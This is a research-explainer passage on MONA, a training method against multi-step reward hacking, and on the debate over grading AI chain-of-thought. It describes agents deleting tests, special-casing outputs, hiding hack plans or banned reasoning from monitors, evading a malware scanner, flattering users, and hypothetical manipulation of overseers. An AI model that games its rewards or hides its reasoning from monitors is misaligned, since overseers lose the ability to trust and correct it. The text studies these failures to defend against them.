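MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns an undeserved reward through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a coding agent might delete the hardest tests and later submit a broken program.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans. In state $s$, it favours the action $a$ that maximises

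$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $V(s')$, the value of the next state, includes all later rewards. Deleting the tests earns nothing at the time, but it raises $V(s')$ because a broken program will then pass. Training therefore reinforces the deletion, even if nobody ever notices it.

*Myopic*, or short-sighted, optimisation drops the second term and maximises $r(s,a)$ alone, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. The agent no longer gains from deleting the tests, but it also no longer gains from reproducing the fault, because the reward for either comes only later.

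MONA therefore adds an approval reward and maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the *instantaneous reward*, which the environment gives for this step, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a hand-written rule. The estimate must not depend on what the action actually caused.

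Suppose an overseer scores reproducing the fault at 0.6 and deleting tests "to simplify the project" at 0.2. One-step training then favours reproducing the fault. The overseer doesn't have to realise that the deletion is half of a trick, as long as it seems less useful than honest work. In an interview on the AI risk research podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said he expects the first steps of a hack to look strange to an overseer and therefore to earn less approval than ordinary work.

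Lindner also distinguished MONA from what people now usually call process supervision, where developers reward individual steps but still train the agent on the sum of those rewards. An agent trained that way can accept a lower reward on one step to earn more on a later one.

### How a shaping reward can change the optimum

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as "a kind of reward shaping", and they want it to change which policy is best. The 1999 theorem rules this out only for potential-based shaping, and approval need not be potential-based. Even a potential-based step reward can change the optimum when the horizon is short.

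Suppose training counts only the next $h$ steps. With potential-based step rewards, the return over those steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h\,\Phi(s_{t+h}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, as they do over a full run, but the agent can influence which state it reaches after $h$ steps, so $\Phi(s_{t+h})$ can affect which action is best. Grześ's remedy of giving final states zero potential removes this term only if the run ends within the horizon.

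With $h = 1$, the agent maximises $r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$. In the earlier example, the coding agent's repairs pass 80% of the time, while special-casing always passes. The table shows what each choice earns under two pairs of potentials when the outcome reward arrives only at the end.

| Potentials of the repair and special-casing states | Steps that count | Repair | Special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
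| +5 and −5 | All | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| +5 and −5 | First only | 5 | −5 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | All | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | First only | 0.8 | 1.0 |

A one-step learner never counts the later repayment of the 5, so repair becomes its best choice. But if the potentials are the true average outcomes, 0.8 and 1.0, the learner special-cases the tests again. The objective changes because the horizon is short and the approval doesn't simply predict the outcome reward.

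Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of the result in the last row. If approval equals the optimal value of the next state, one-step training produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward, because approval adds back the term that myopic optimisation removed.

This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, which requires the step reward and the learner to use the same discount factor. One-step training has a discount factor of $\gamma = 0$, which reduces the potential-based reward to $-\Phi(s)$. That is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. Approval can determine the choice in MONA because the overseer considers later consequences, while the learner is trained only on the immediate reward.

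A related result gives a limited performance guarantee. If approval is the value of the next state under some expert's policy, then a perfectly optimised agent earns, on average, at least as much reward as the expert would from any starting state. An agent trained to imitate the expert could only match it. However, the guarantee covers only measured reward, which the developer may distrust.

### Which later states the agent has an incentive to control

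MONA's main safety result, Theorem 3.1, uses a *causal influence diagram*, which has arrows from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. Earlier work showed that the agent has this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through the variable, to a reward that counts for that action.

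The theorem numbers the states so that action $a_i$ leads to state $s_i$. Under ordinary training, every later reward counts, and the chain

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j$$

reaches all of them. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count for action $a_i$. The agent has an incentive to control those two rewards and the state $s_i$, but nothing after them.

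For the coding agent, this removes the incentive to delete tests now so that a later submission will pass. The agent still has an incentive to make the deletion sound sensible, since approval is one of the two rewards it can still gain from controlling. The proof also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see how the task ends before scoring its first step, that arrow exists, and the agent again has an incentive to delete tests to help a later submission pass.

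Farquhar and colleagues caution that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model might pursue a hack because of goals it acquired in some other way. It might also take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good by itself, although they consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

They also found no simple rule linking the horizon to the total reward. In one example, as Lindner recalled it to Filan, an agent chooses between an upper path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a lower path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. A one-step learner takes the upper path and ends with 91. A two-step learner compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends with −91. A three-step learner takes the upper path again. Lindner said the team looked for assumptions that would rule out such cases and give a stronger theorem, but found none they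 were happy with.

### Tests that any program can pass

The evidence for MONA comes mainly from three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps, first writing ten tests from a description of the problem and then writing a program. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

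Farquhar and colleagues used the same scores for ordinary training and for MONA. The only difference was whether the program's score could also reinforce the choice of tests. They ran each method ten times and checked the programs on held-out tests.

Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer. In a task to count something in a list, for instance, a test could use an empty list and expect 0, and a program that always returned 0 would pass. Such programs scored well in training but poorly on the held-out tests. MONA's programs earned less reward in training but did better on the held-out tests. Under ordinary training, the model hacked the reward even though the reward included a score for the first step, so in this case adding step rewards was not enough without shortening the horizon.

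The reward was fairly easy to exploit. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for the program, so a model would gain overall by giving up the entire test score to get most of the program score. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement in training, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent this way.

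Filan asked why MONA's model didn't write easy tests too, since they were just as correct as harder ones. Lindner thought the model that scored the tests probably gave higher scores to more thorough ones, despite its instructions. The team never tried a scorer that checked only correctness. Such a scorer would rate easy and thorough tests equally, so MONA would remove the incentive to write easy tests without adding one to write thorough ones. The model's habits from before training would then determine which kind it wrote.

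### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it in 70% of cases. A model that ignored nationality could therefore be right only about 70% of the time.

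Ordinary training produced a model that used nationality despite the monitor. MONA's model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and its score barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The short applications made the task easier. Nothing rewarded the model for including useful facts in the summary, but it had room to repeat nearly everything. Lindner expects that with long applications and short summaries, MONA would have done worse unless the approval also covered how useful the summary was.

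The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used an agent in a small grid instead of a language model. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. It earned a reward of 1 for each box that went in and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole, but the agent could cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in two boxes.

The researchers trained an expert policy to push in only one box, using a reward that correctly described the task. They then used that expert's value function, calculated with the flawed reward, as the approval. If the expert would need six more moves to score, the state is worth $1 - 6 \times 0.01 = 0.94$. A move in the right direction leads to a state worth 0.95, while a detour towards the camera might lead to one worth 0.93. Cheating might earn $2 - 0.14 = 1.86$ over 14 moves, but the expert would never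 push in a second box, so its values don't include that reward.

With this approval, the one-step agent did the task as intended. The researchers then lengthened the horizon, using a version of MONA that sums the rewards over a fixed number of steps and takes the approval at the end. This resembles the shaping formula above, where the potential at the edge of the horizon is left over. Agents began to cheat once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second reward.

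A longer horizon helped when the approval was poor. The researchers added random errors to the expert's values, and when the errors were large, the one-step agent often failed to do the task at all. Looking further ahead let the agent use real rewards to correct some of the overseer's mistakes. Lindner recalled that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour. As approval got worse, the shortest workable horizon increased, while the horizon at which cheating began hardly changed. With a bad enough overseer, a developer could therefore find that any horizon long enough for the task is also long enough to allow cheating.

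Random errors are also a fairly mild test, because they are as likely to count against the first step of a hack as for it, whereas a human overseer may make the same mistake every time. Lindner agreed that consistent errors could be more of a problem, especially if they favour actions that set up a hack. He doubted they usually would, but called this an open question.

### When outcomes leak into the approval

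One way to estimate whether a step is useful is to let another agent finish the task from there and score the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, made a decision from each summary, and the decision's score became the approval for the summary. The horizon was still one step, but reward hacking returned. The model learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to decide partly by nationality.

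This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.1, because the agent was controlling its approval, which it has an incentive to do under the theorem. The approval happened to contain the outcome reward. In the coding example, the approval had moved from +5 and −5 towards 0.8 and 1.0.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Main drawback |
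|---|---|
| Overseers predict whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | They can't approve of plans that they couldn't carry out |
| Overseers predict how useful the action is if the agent carries on | They have to see why the action helps |
| A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the estimate | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
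| Overseers finish the task in a simulator or in reality, and their score becomes the approval | The agent can nudge them into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is the same as ordinary training |

The MONA paper expects that in many cases the right approval score will be the overseer's prediction of how useful an action is, given that the agent will carry on from there. It puts the scores in its main language-model experiments in this category. Replacing the overseer's prediction with a prediction market could easily undo the benefit, even though a market seems more rigorous. If traders bet on whether the coding agent's tests will pass, an accurate market will price special-casing at 1.0 and repair at 0.8. The developer would need traders to bet on something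 else, such as whether an independent programmer will later judge the bug fixed.

The ranking rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. The loan experiment tested something close to having overseers finish the task, but used a frozen model in their place. The researchers left a systematic comparison to future work.

### An attempt to learn the approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) begins such a comparison on the grid task. Developers will rarely have an expert whose values they can calculate exactly, so Heath replaced the expert with a learned overseer. This overseer had two simple classifiers, one predicting the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

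The table compares the best result from the learned overseer with the results the original team released for neural network agents.

| | Ordinary training | MONA with the expert's values | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The first two columns confirm what the released data contain, but they don't come from new training runs. Heath did re-run the simpler version of the experiment, in which the agent stores its values in a table. The last column comes from a short pilot in which the agent never cheated but seldom completed the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. With a longer run, the agent might have learned to do the task or to cheat.

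The learned overseer also needed examples labelled as hacking. Labelling them is easy on a grid with one known hack, but MONA is supposed to help when nobody can recognise the hack. In a fairer test, someone who doesn't know about the camera would judge which moves seem useful, and the overseer would be trained only on those judgements.

### Good strategies that nobody foresees

MONA discourages both harmful and brilliant plans when overseers don't understand them, because it can't tell the two apart. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be excellent. An agent trained on human approval would have found such a move hard or impossible to learn. In Go, this would make the agent weaker without making it safer, because the rules define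 winning exactly and leave no way to hack the reward.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example less damaging to MONA than it seems. Lee Sedol and the commentators didn't dismiss the move once they saw it, and many of the opening moves Go programs discovered make sense to people after about ten more moves. Filan suggested testing this by training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea, though neither claimed to know what the result would be.

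Lindner expects agents trained with MONA to surpass their overseers because it is easier to judge a proposal than to think of one. When he advises students, he often recognises an excellent research idea that he wouldn't have had himself. An agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than he is, and better still if stronger researchers judged its proposals. This is plausible for ideas whose merit is visible early, but less so for work like that of Byrnes's aeroplane designer, where an outsider can't easily see the merit of a single step.

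### Hacking within one step

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes special-cased its own tests. Because this happened entirely within the program-writing step, MONA did not discourage it. The researchers relied on the length penalty instead, since a program with a special case for every test is usually longer than a real solution.

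A chatbot that flatters its user is another example, because a single flattering answer earns the reward. Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA, since it optimises one response at a time. Such training still produces flattery, so a short horizon isn't enough when overseers approve of the wrong thing.

A developer using MONA can try to choose steps short enough to judge. Lindner gave the example of letting an agent work on a research problem for an hour and then asking whether its approach is good, instead of waiting a day and scoring the result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A longer step gives the agent more room to find good solutions, but also to carry out an entire hack. For a very capable agent, the longest safe step might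 be too short to be useful, and nobody yet knows how to measure its length.

### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had questioned the value of short horizons in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). One of his arguments is mathematical. Let $M(s,a)$ be any approval reward, and define an ordinary reward by

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

An agent trained on $R$ over the full horizon earns $R$ now plus the discounted value of the next state. If the next state's value equals the highest approval available there, the two $\gamma$ terms cancel and the total is $M(s,a)$, so full-horizon training on $R$ and one-step training on $M$ make the same actions optimal. In principle, any policy that can be made optimal with a short horizon can also be made optimal with a long one, so the short horizon isn't safe in itself.

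The equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its rewards, as Ngo recognised. Suppose one state lets the agent add 10 to every later score. A full-horizon learner has a strong incentive to reach that state, while a one-step learner gains nothing by moving towards it unless the overseer approves of the move. MONA's advantage therefore depends on a gap between the reward the developer intends and the reward the agent can obtain.

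Ngo also argues that an overseer who looks far enough ahead to be useful can fall for a long-term manipulation. Suppose an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, trying to produce a bestseller. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which will contain persuasive propaganda in favour of AI. If the imagined propaganda persuades the overseer, or just seems likely to sell, the overseer approves of the first paragraph more. Training then reinforces the whole plan, even though it rewards only one paragraph at a time.

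When Filan raised this, Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but said training is unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, and at each stage the manipulative version of the first paragraph would have to earn more approval than an honest one. That might well happen if the model was already trying to manipulate its overseer, but MONA wouldn't normally push a model in that direction.

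Filan wasn't fully convinced and offered a deliberately unrealistic counterexample. An AI designs a chemical that happens to make people slightly intoxicated and well disposed towards the AI. The overseer predicts that he will approve of the chemical once he has tried it, takes this as a good sign and approves now. Each slightly stronger version then earns a little more approval, so ordinary gradual training is enough to find the chemical. Lindner had no answer to the example as Filan told it. He said the future reward had leaked into the approval, much as it would from a simulator or a prediction market.

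Lindner and Filan agreed that MONA fails when overseers foresee a high reward but not the bad means of getting it. If overseers don't foresee the reward, they give no approval for it, and if they also foresee the means, they disapprove. Lindner thinks overseers will rarely foresee the reward without the means. Filan suggested that this could happen whenever an AI delegates work to a company or another program. An overseer may be confident that the company will meet its profit target without knowing how. Lindner agreed that approving the plan on that basis would reintroduce the outcome reward, and said he had no general way to avoid it.

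Delegation is so common in business and software that this combination may be less rare than Lindner thinks. Overseers could refuse to approve plans whose workings they can't follow, which would be safer but would also rule out much ordinary work. MONA may still be useful despite Ngo's objection, but its benefit depends on overseers who have enough foresight to recognise useful steps and who don't approve of a step simply because they expect it to score well.

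### When the trade might be worth making

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring first. Those systems could do only limited harm, and developers could usually detect a hack and change the reward to stop it. The advice depends on what systems can do and how well people can check them, so it doesn't automatically apply to more capable agents.

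They think the balance shifts when developers can no longer expect to detect or correct important hacks. It may shift sooner for properties where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable. Suppose an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer adds the scanner's result to the reward and continues ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would get no extra approval unless the overseer saw some use for it. The scanner could then still help detect the behaviour, although the overseer would have to judge whether sending the code was acceptable.

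## Rewards on written reasoning that agree or conflict with the outcome reward

A developer who doubts that overseers can judge an agent's actions may want to score its written reasoning as well. Suppose the coding agent writes in its chain of thought that it can't find the fault and will return the expected outputs instead, and then does so. The special-casing is easier to see in the reasoning than in the code, so the developer might try to stop it by penalising reasoning like this. The agent can avoid that penalty either by not special-casing the tests or by special-casing them without writing about it.

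### Two rewards for one response

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, offer a way to predict, before training, when a reward on written reasoning will make that reasoning less informative. They model the training of a language model as reinforcement learning with a reward made of two terms. If $c$ is the chain of thought and $y$ is the final output, such as the code the agent submits, the reward is

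$$R(c,y) = R_{\text{out}}(y) + R_{\text{cot}}(c)$$

They want to know how the second term affects *monitorability*, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if a model is taking dangerous actions. This differs from *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. If an agent omits half its reasons for choosing a repair, its chain of thought is not fully faithful, but a monitor can still rely on it to detect special-casing if the agent always mentions it.

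Kaufmann and colleagues classify the output reward and the reasoning reward as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. Informally, they are aligned if the reasoning that earns the reasoning reward also helps the model earn the output reward, and orthogonal if the model can improve on either without affecting the other. They conflict if the reasoning reward penalises what a model would openly write while working towards a high output reward. The table applies these classes to the coding agent.

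| Class | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Only real repairs pass the tests, and the reasoning earns reward for locating the fault | Improves |
| Orthogonal | The reasoning earns reward for being in plain English | None |
| In conflict | Special-casing passes the tests, and the reasoning loses reward for mentioning it | Worsens |

Whether a reward on reasoning agrees or conflicts with the output reward depends on both rewards, so a developer can remove a conflict by changing only the output reward. For example, a penalty for mentioning special-casing no longer conflicts with the output reward once the developer adds hidden tests that special-cased code fails, because an agent that openly plans a repair can then do best on both.

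Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework by classifying a set of training environments, training language models in them and measuring how monitorability changed. In-conflict rewards reduced monitorability, as predicted, and were also difficult to optimise. Both main findings concern in-conflict rewards, so they are less direct evidence for the framework's other prediction, that aligned rewards make reasoning easier to monitor.

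The framework also relies on someone classifying the rewards correctly. A developer who believes that nobody can cheat the tests would see no conflict between the outcome reward and a penalty for mentioning cheating. If the agent then finds a way to cheat, the two do conflict, and the penalty discourages the agent from mentioning the cheating, which is what the developer most needs to know about.

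### Changing the text and changing the action

An in-conflict reward is meant to change which action is best, but it may change only the text. To see why, suppose that a model can combine any reasoning with any output. The best total is then the sum of two separate maxima:

$$\max_{c,\,y}\,\big[R_{\text{out}}(y) + R_{\text{cot}}(c)\big] = \max_y R_{\text{out}}(y) + \max_c R_{\text{cot}}(c)$$

An optimal policy maximizes both the outcome reward and the reward on reasoning, so its output is still outcome-optimal however large the reward on reasoning is. For such a model, any reward that depends only on the chain of thought is a tie-breaker between different ways of writing the reasoning.

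The three classes therefore don't correspond to policy invariance, tie-breaking and a change of objective. For example, a reward for plain English is orthogonal to the test results, but it makes a policy that reasons in private abbreviations suboptimal. And although an in-conflict penalty is meant to change the objective, a perfectly flexible model could avoid it by changing only its written reasoning.

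For the penalty to redirect the agent, what the agent writes has to affect what it can do. Let $V(c)$ be the highest average output reward the model can earn after writing $c$. The best reasoning then maximises

$$V(c) + R_{\text{cot}}(c)$$

In the earlier hard bug example, repairs pass 80% of the time, and special-casing always passes if the agent plans it in writing. The developer now deducts 0.3 for reasoning that mentions special-casing. If the agent special-cases without writing about it, it passes with probability $q$.

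| Written reasoning | Action | Output reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to special-case | Special-casing | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Plans a repair | Repair | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Doesn't mention special-casing | Special-casing | $q$ | 0 | $q$ |

Any penalty above 0.2 makes open special-casing worse than repair, but repair becomes optimal only if $q$ is below 0.8. If the agent can special-case just as well without writing about it, $q$ is 1 and the agent still special-cases. Raising the penalty to 5,000 wouldn't help, because the agent in the last row never incurs it. Changing the optimum is therefore necessary to redirect the agent but not sufficient, because the new optimum may be the old action with different text.

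This happened with the ordinarily trained model in MONA's loan experiment. OpenAI found in 2025 that strong penalties on suspicious reasoning could leave the misbehaviour in place and make it harder to see.

A developer in that position may be worse off, because the agent still special-cases the tests but the monitor now flags fewer runs, which looks like an improvement. Only a check that doesn't rely on the same reasoning, such as hidden tests, would show whether the agent's actions have changed.

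### When a model has to think in writing

How far $q$ falls below 1 depends on how much the model needs the text. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a model might reason in writing because it can't do the task otherwise, or because it just tends to think out loud.

The first reason is the structure of the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. Within a single pass through the network, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. A long enough sequence of thoughts, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through text that the model writes and then reads back, so the chain of thought serves as its working memory.

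Returning the expected output for a known test input takes little planning, so $q$ is probably close to 1 for simple special-casing. It may be much lower for something like a long sabotage plan. An in-conflict penalty would then be more likely to redirect the model, because leaving the plan out of its reasoning would make the plan harder to carry out. This is some reason for optimism, since Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require extended reasoning. They stress, though, that even if a model needs to write some reasoning, the incriminating part may not appear, or people may not understand it.

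A model's need to write out its reasoning may also explain why Kaufmann and colleagues found in-conflict rewards difficult to optimise. If the model needs the penalised reasoning to earn the output reward, it can't easily increase both rewards. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Training could raise a reward for correctness or a reward for faithfulness on its own, but the model learned little from their sum. This doesn't establish a conflict in Kaufmann and colleagues' sense, since two noisy rewards can also interfere with each other for other reasons. Slow learning is also a weak safeguard, because the model may still learn to change its text if training continues long enough.

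### Rewards designed to agree

Some researchers try to avoid the conflict by designing a reasoning reward that agrees with the outcome reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) trains one model to write a plan that a second, frozen model uses to solve a problem. The plan's reward is a score for its reasoning multiplied by how much it improves the second model's result, so a well-reasoned plan that doesn't help earns nothing. On coding and mathematics benchmarks, the two models did better with this reward than with one based only on the second model's results.

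This agreement helps when the developer trusts the results. If the second model can pass its tests by special-casing them, a plan that explains how to do so also counts as useful, and only the quality score can penalize it. In one of MONA's experiments, scoring text by its effect on a frozen model's decisions also brought back reward hacking.

Another option is to gate the reward, giving credit only when the answer is correct and the chain of thought is consistent with it. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tests this on models that reason about images, after finding that training them for accuracy often made their reasoning less faithful. The gate helped keep answers and reasoning consistent, but the researchers report that training also collapsed onto shortcuts instead of teaching the model to tell valid reasoning from invalid. Consistency is also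 a weak requirement for safety, since an agent that openly plans to special-case the tests and then does so is consistent.

Researchers can also reward reasoning for being informative. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes earlier work that rewards a chain of thought for helping a simulator predict what the model would do if its input were different. For the coding agent, the simulator might have to predict whether the submitted program would still work on new inputs. An agent that hid its special-casing would make that prediction harder and so receive less reward. This would encourage the agent to disclose the special-casing, but wouldn't by itself encourage it to fix the program.

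*Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes how training updates the model but keeps the rewards the same, so it does not require deciding which reasoning deserves a higher score. Any effect on faithfulness would then come from the learning method rather than a new objective, so policy invariance is not relevant to it.

Developers may have reason to reward some properties of written reasoning even if they don't want to censor it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model rewarded only for correct answers may write reasoning that nobody can check or that has little influence on its answer. The paper proposes additional rewards for reasoning that can be checked and that affects the answer. A developer who never scores the reasoning avoids one way of making it misleading, but can't assume that it will be informative.

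### The dispute over training on written reasoning

Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" in 2023 because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse. That argument is strongest when the reader wants the steps themselves, as in a written solution to a mathematics problem, because improving the steps then improves the solution.

Reasoning models write at length before answering, and training usually rewards only the final output. Korbak and colleagues compare this reasoning to a network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their effect on the result. The reasoning may therefore show developers things that training penalises in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. A developer who also grades the reasoning for good behaviour rewards the model for leaving those things out.

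Many safety researchers therefore advise against training on the chain of thought. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the general argument in 2022. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The developer can't tell from the detector how much of each the model has learned.

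*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for more openness to training against chain-of-thought monitors. All alignment training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, including human or AI judgements of a model's outputs, and the post cites the fairly good behaviour of today's models as evidence that this can work. It quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who warns against holding some measures to a stricter standard than others without evidence that they are more fragile.

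Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that the priority is to have a detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on an agent's behaviour can still check its reasoning, but one who trains on the reasoning needs other evidence, perhaps from inside the network, and may not yet have a method that works. Nanda agreed that chains of thought are unusually readable and useful, but objected to treating all internal measures as a single technique that either survives training or doesn't.

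A calculation by Matt MacDermott, also described in the post, shows how useful a detector can be when it is not used in training. Suppose 10 of every 100 training recipes produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. If a developer tries all 100 recipes and discards the models that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so the chance that a surviving model is aligned rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead trains the models with a penalty for failing, and they can easily learn to get round the test, they all pass and the chance stays at about 10%.

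The calculation assumes that choosing among models doesn't favour those that evade the test, but this assumption becomes weaker with repeated selection. Korbak and colleagues note that even using a monitor to find and repair flaws in training environments could put evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought over many training runs. Choosing a model in this way should still put much less pressure on the chain of thought than rewarding the model on every response.

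The form of the training probably matters too. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that rewards for clear reasoning may be roughly orthogonal to most output rewards, while penalties for thoughts about reward hacking conflict with them. It also treats deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason from written safety rules, as less worrying than penalising bad thoughts. In deliberative alignment, the model learns from examples in which a copy of itself reasons about the rules before answering. This still trains the chain of thought, but the examples show the model what to consider, whereas a penalty only discourages it from mentioning something.

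Another suggestion is to use several different monitors. In an Anthropic experiment that the post cites, models trained with only an output monitor or only a reasoning monitor learned to get past it. Models trained with both could no longer use their reasoning to succeed without alerting the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, but the experiment used an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a more capable one might manage this.

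Korbak and colleagues don't recommend an absolute ban either. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that process supervision could improve models' reasoning enough to justify a small loss of monitorability. A developer would need to measure both effects. If a penalty reduces suspicious reasoning but not the rate of misbehaviour on held-out checks, it has made the model somewhat harder to monitor without improving its behaviour.

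### OpenAI's rule for graders

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought but has sometimes broken it by accident. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

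Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but describes a kind of damage that the evidence could miss. Suppose a model occasionally mentions a wish for power, and the grader lowers its reward only when it does. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its reasoning on everything else, and so its monitorability score, stays the same. Its reasoning might still reveal a later attempt to do something harmful, but the developer would have lost an early warning about the model's goals.

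The exposure was small as a share of training but perhaps not in absolute terms. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research estimates that seeing the reasoning could have changed up to 1% of that grader's scores without OpenAI's tests detecting it. If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, that would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this is enough to matter, because the company doesn't publish how much reinforcement learning it does.

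Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Developers evidently need automatic checks to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

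OpenAI included the rule in its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company describes them as initial best practices for training frontier models and expects them to change. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. It also recommends tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit their training environments.

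Following both recommendations means changing the objective through $R_{\text{out}}$ and leaving $R_{\text{cot}}$ at zero. The coding agent would lose reward for submitting a special case, whatever it had written beforehand, so omitting the plan from its reasoning wouldn't help it avoid the penalty. A separate monitor could still read the reasoning without affecting the reward.

Some pressure on the reasoning remains even then, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the output. A model that learns to sound harmless in its answers may come to sound harmless in its reasoning too. Redwood Research thinks this spillover may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did. However, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current frontier scales doesn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. OpenAI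 wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which makes sense if a rule about graders can't remove every source of pressure.

A drawback of the rule is that the grader can't read the agent's plan, so it has to recognise special-casing from the code alone. If the grader misses it, training reinforces special-casing even when the reasoning describes it in full.

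## Penalties and constraints that are meant to change behaviour

A penalty on the code an agent submits is meant to change which policy is best. Researchers in *safe reinforcement learning* assume the same aim. They want a robot to do its task well without crashing, and they expect this to lower the reward somewhat. They can't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, so they prove other properties of the new policy, such as that it never enters a forbidden state.

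### How large a penalty has to be

The simplest method is to subtract a fixed penalty $p$ when the agent fails, for instance by crashing. This deliberately uses the leftover term from the 1999 proof. A crash ends the run, so no later step can offset the penalty.

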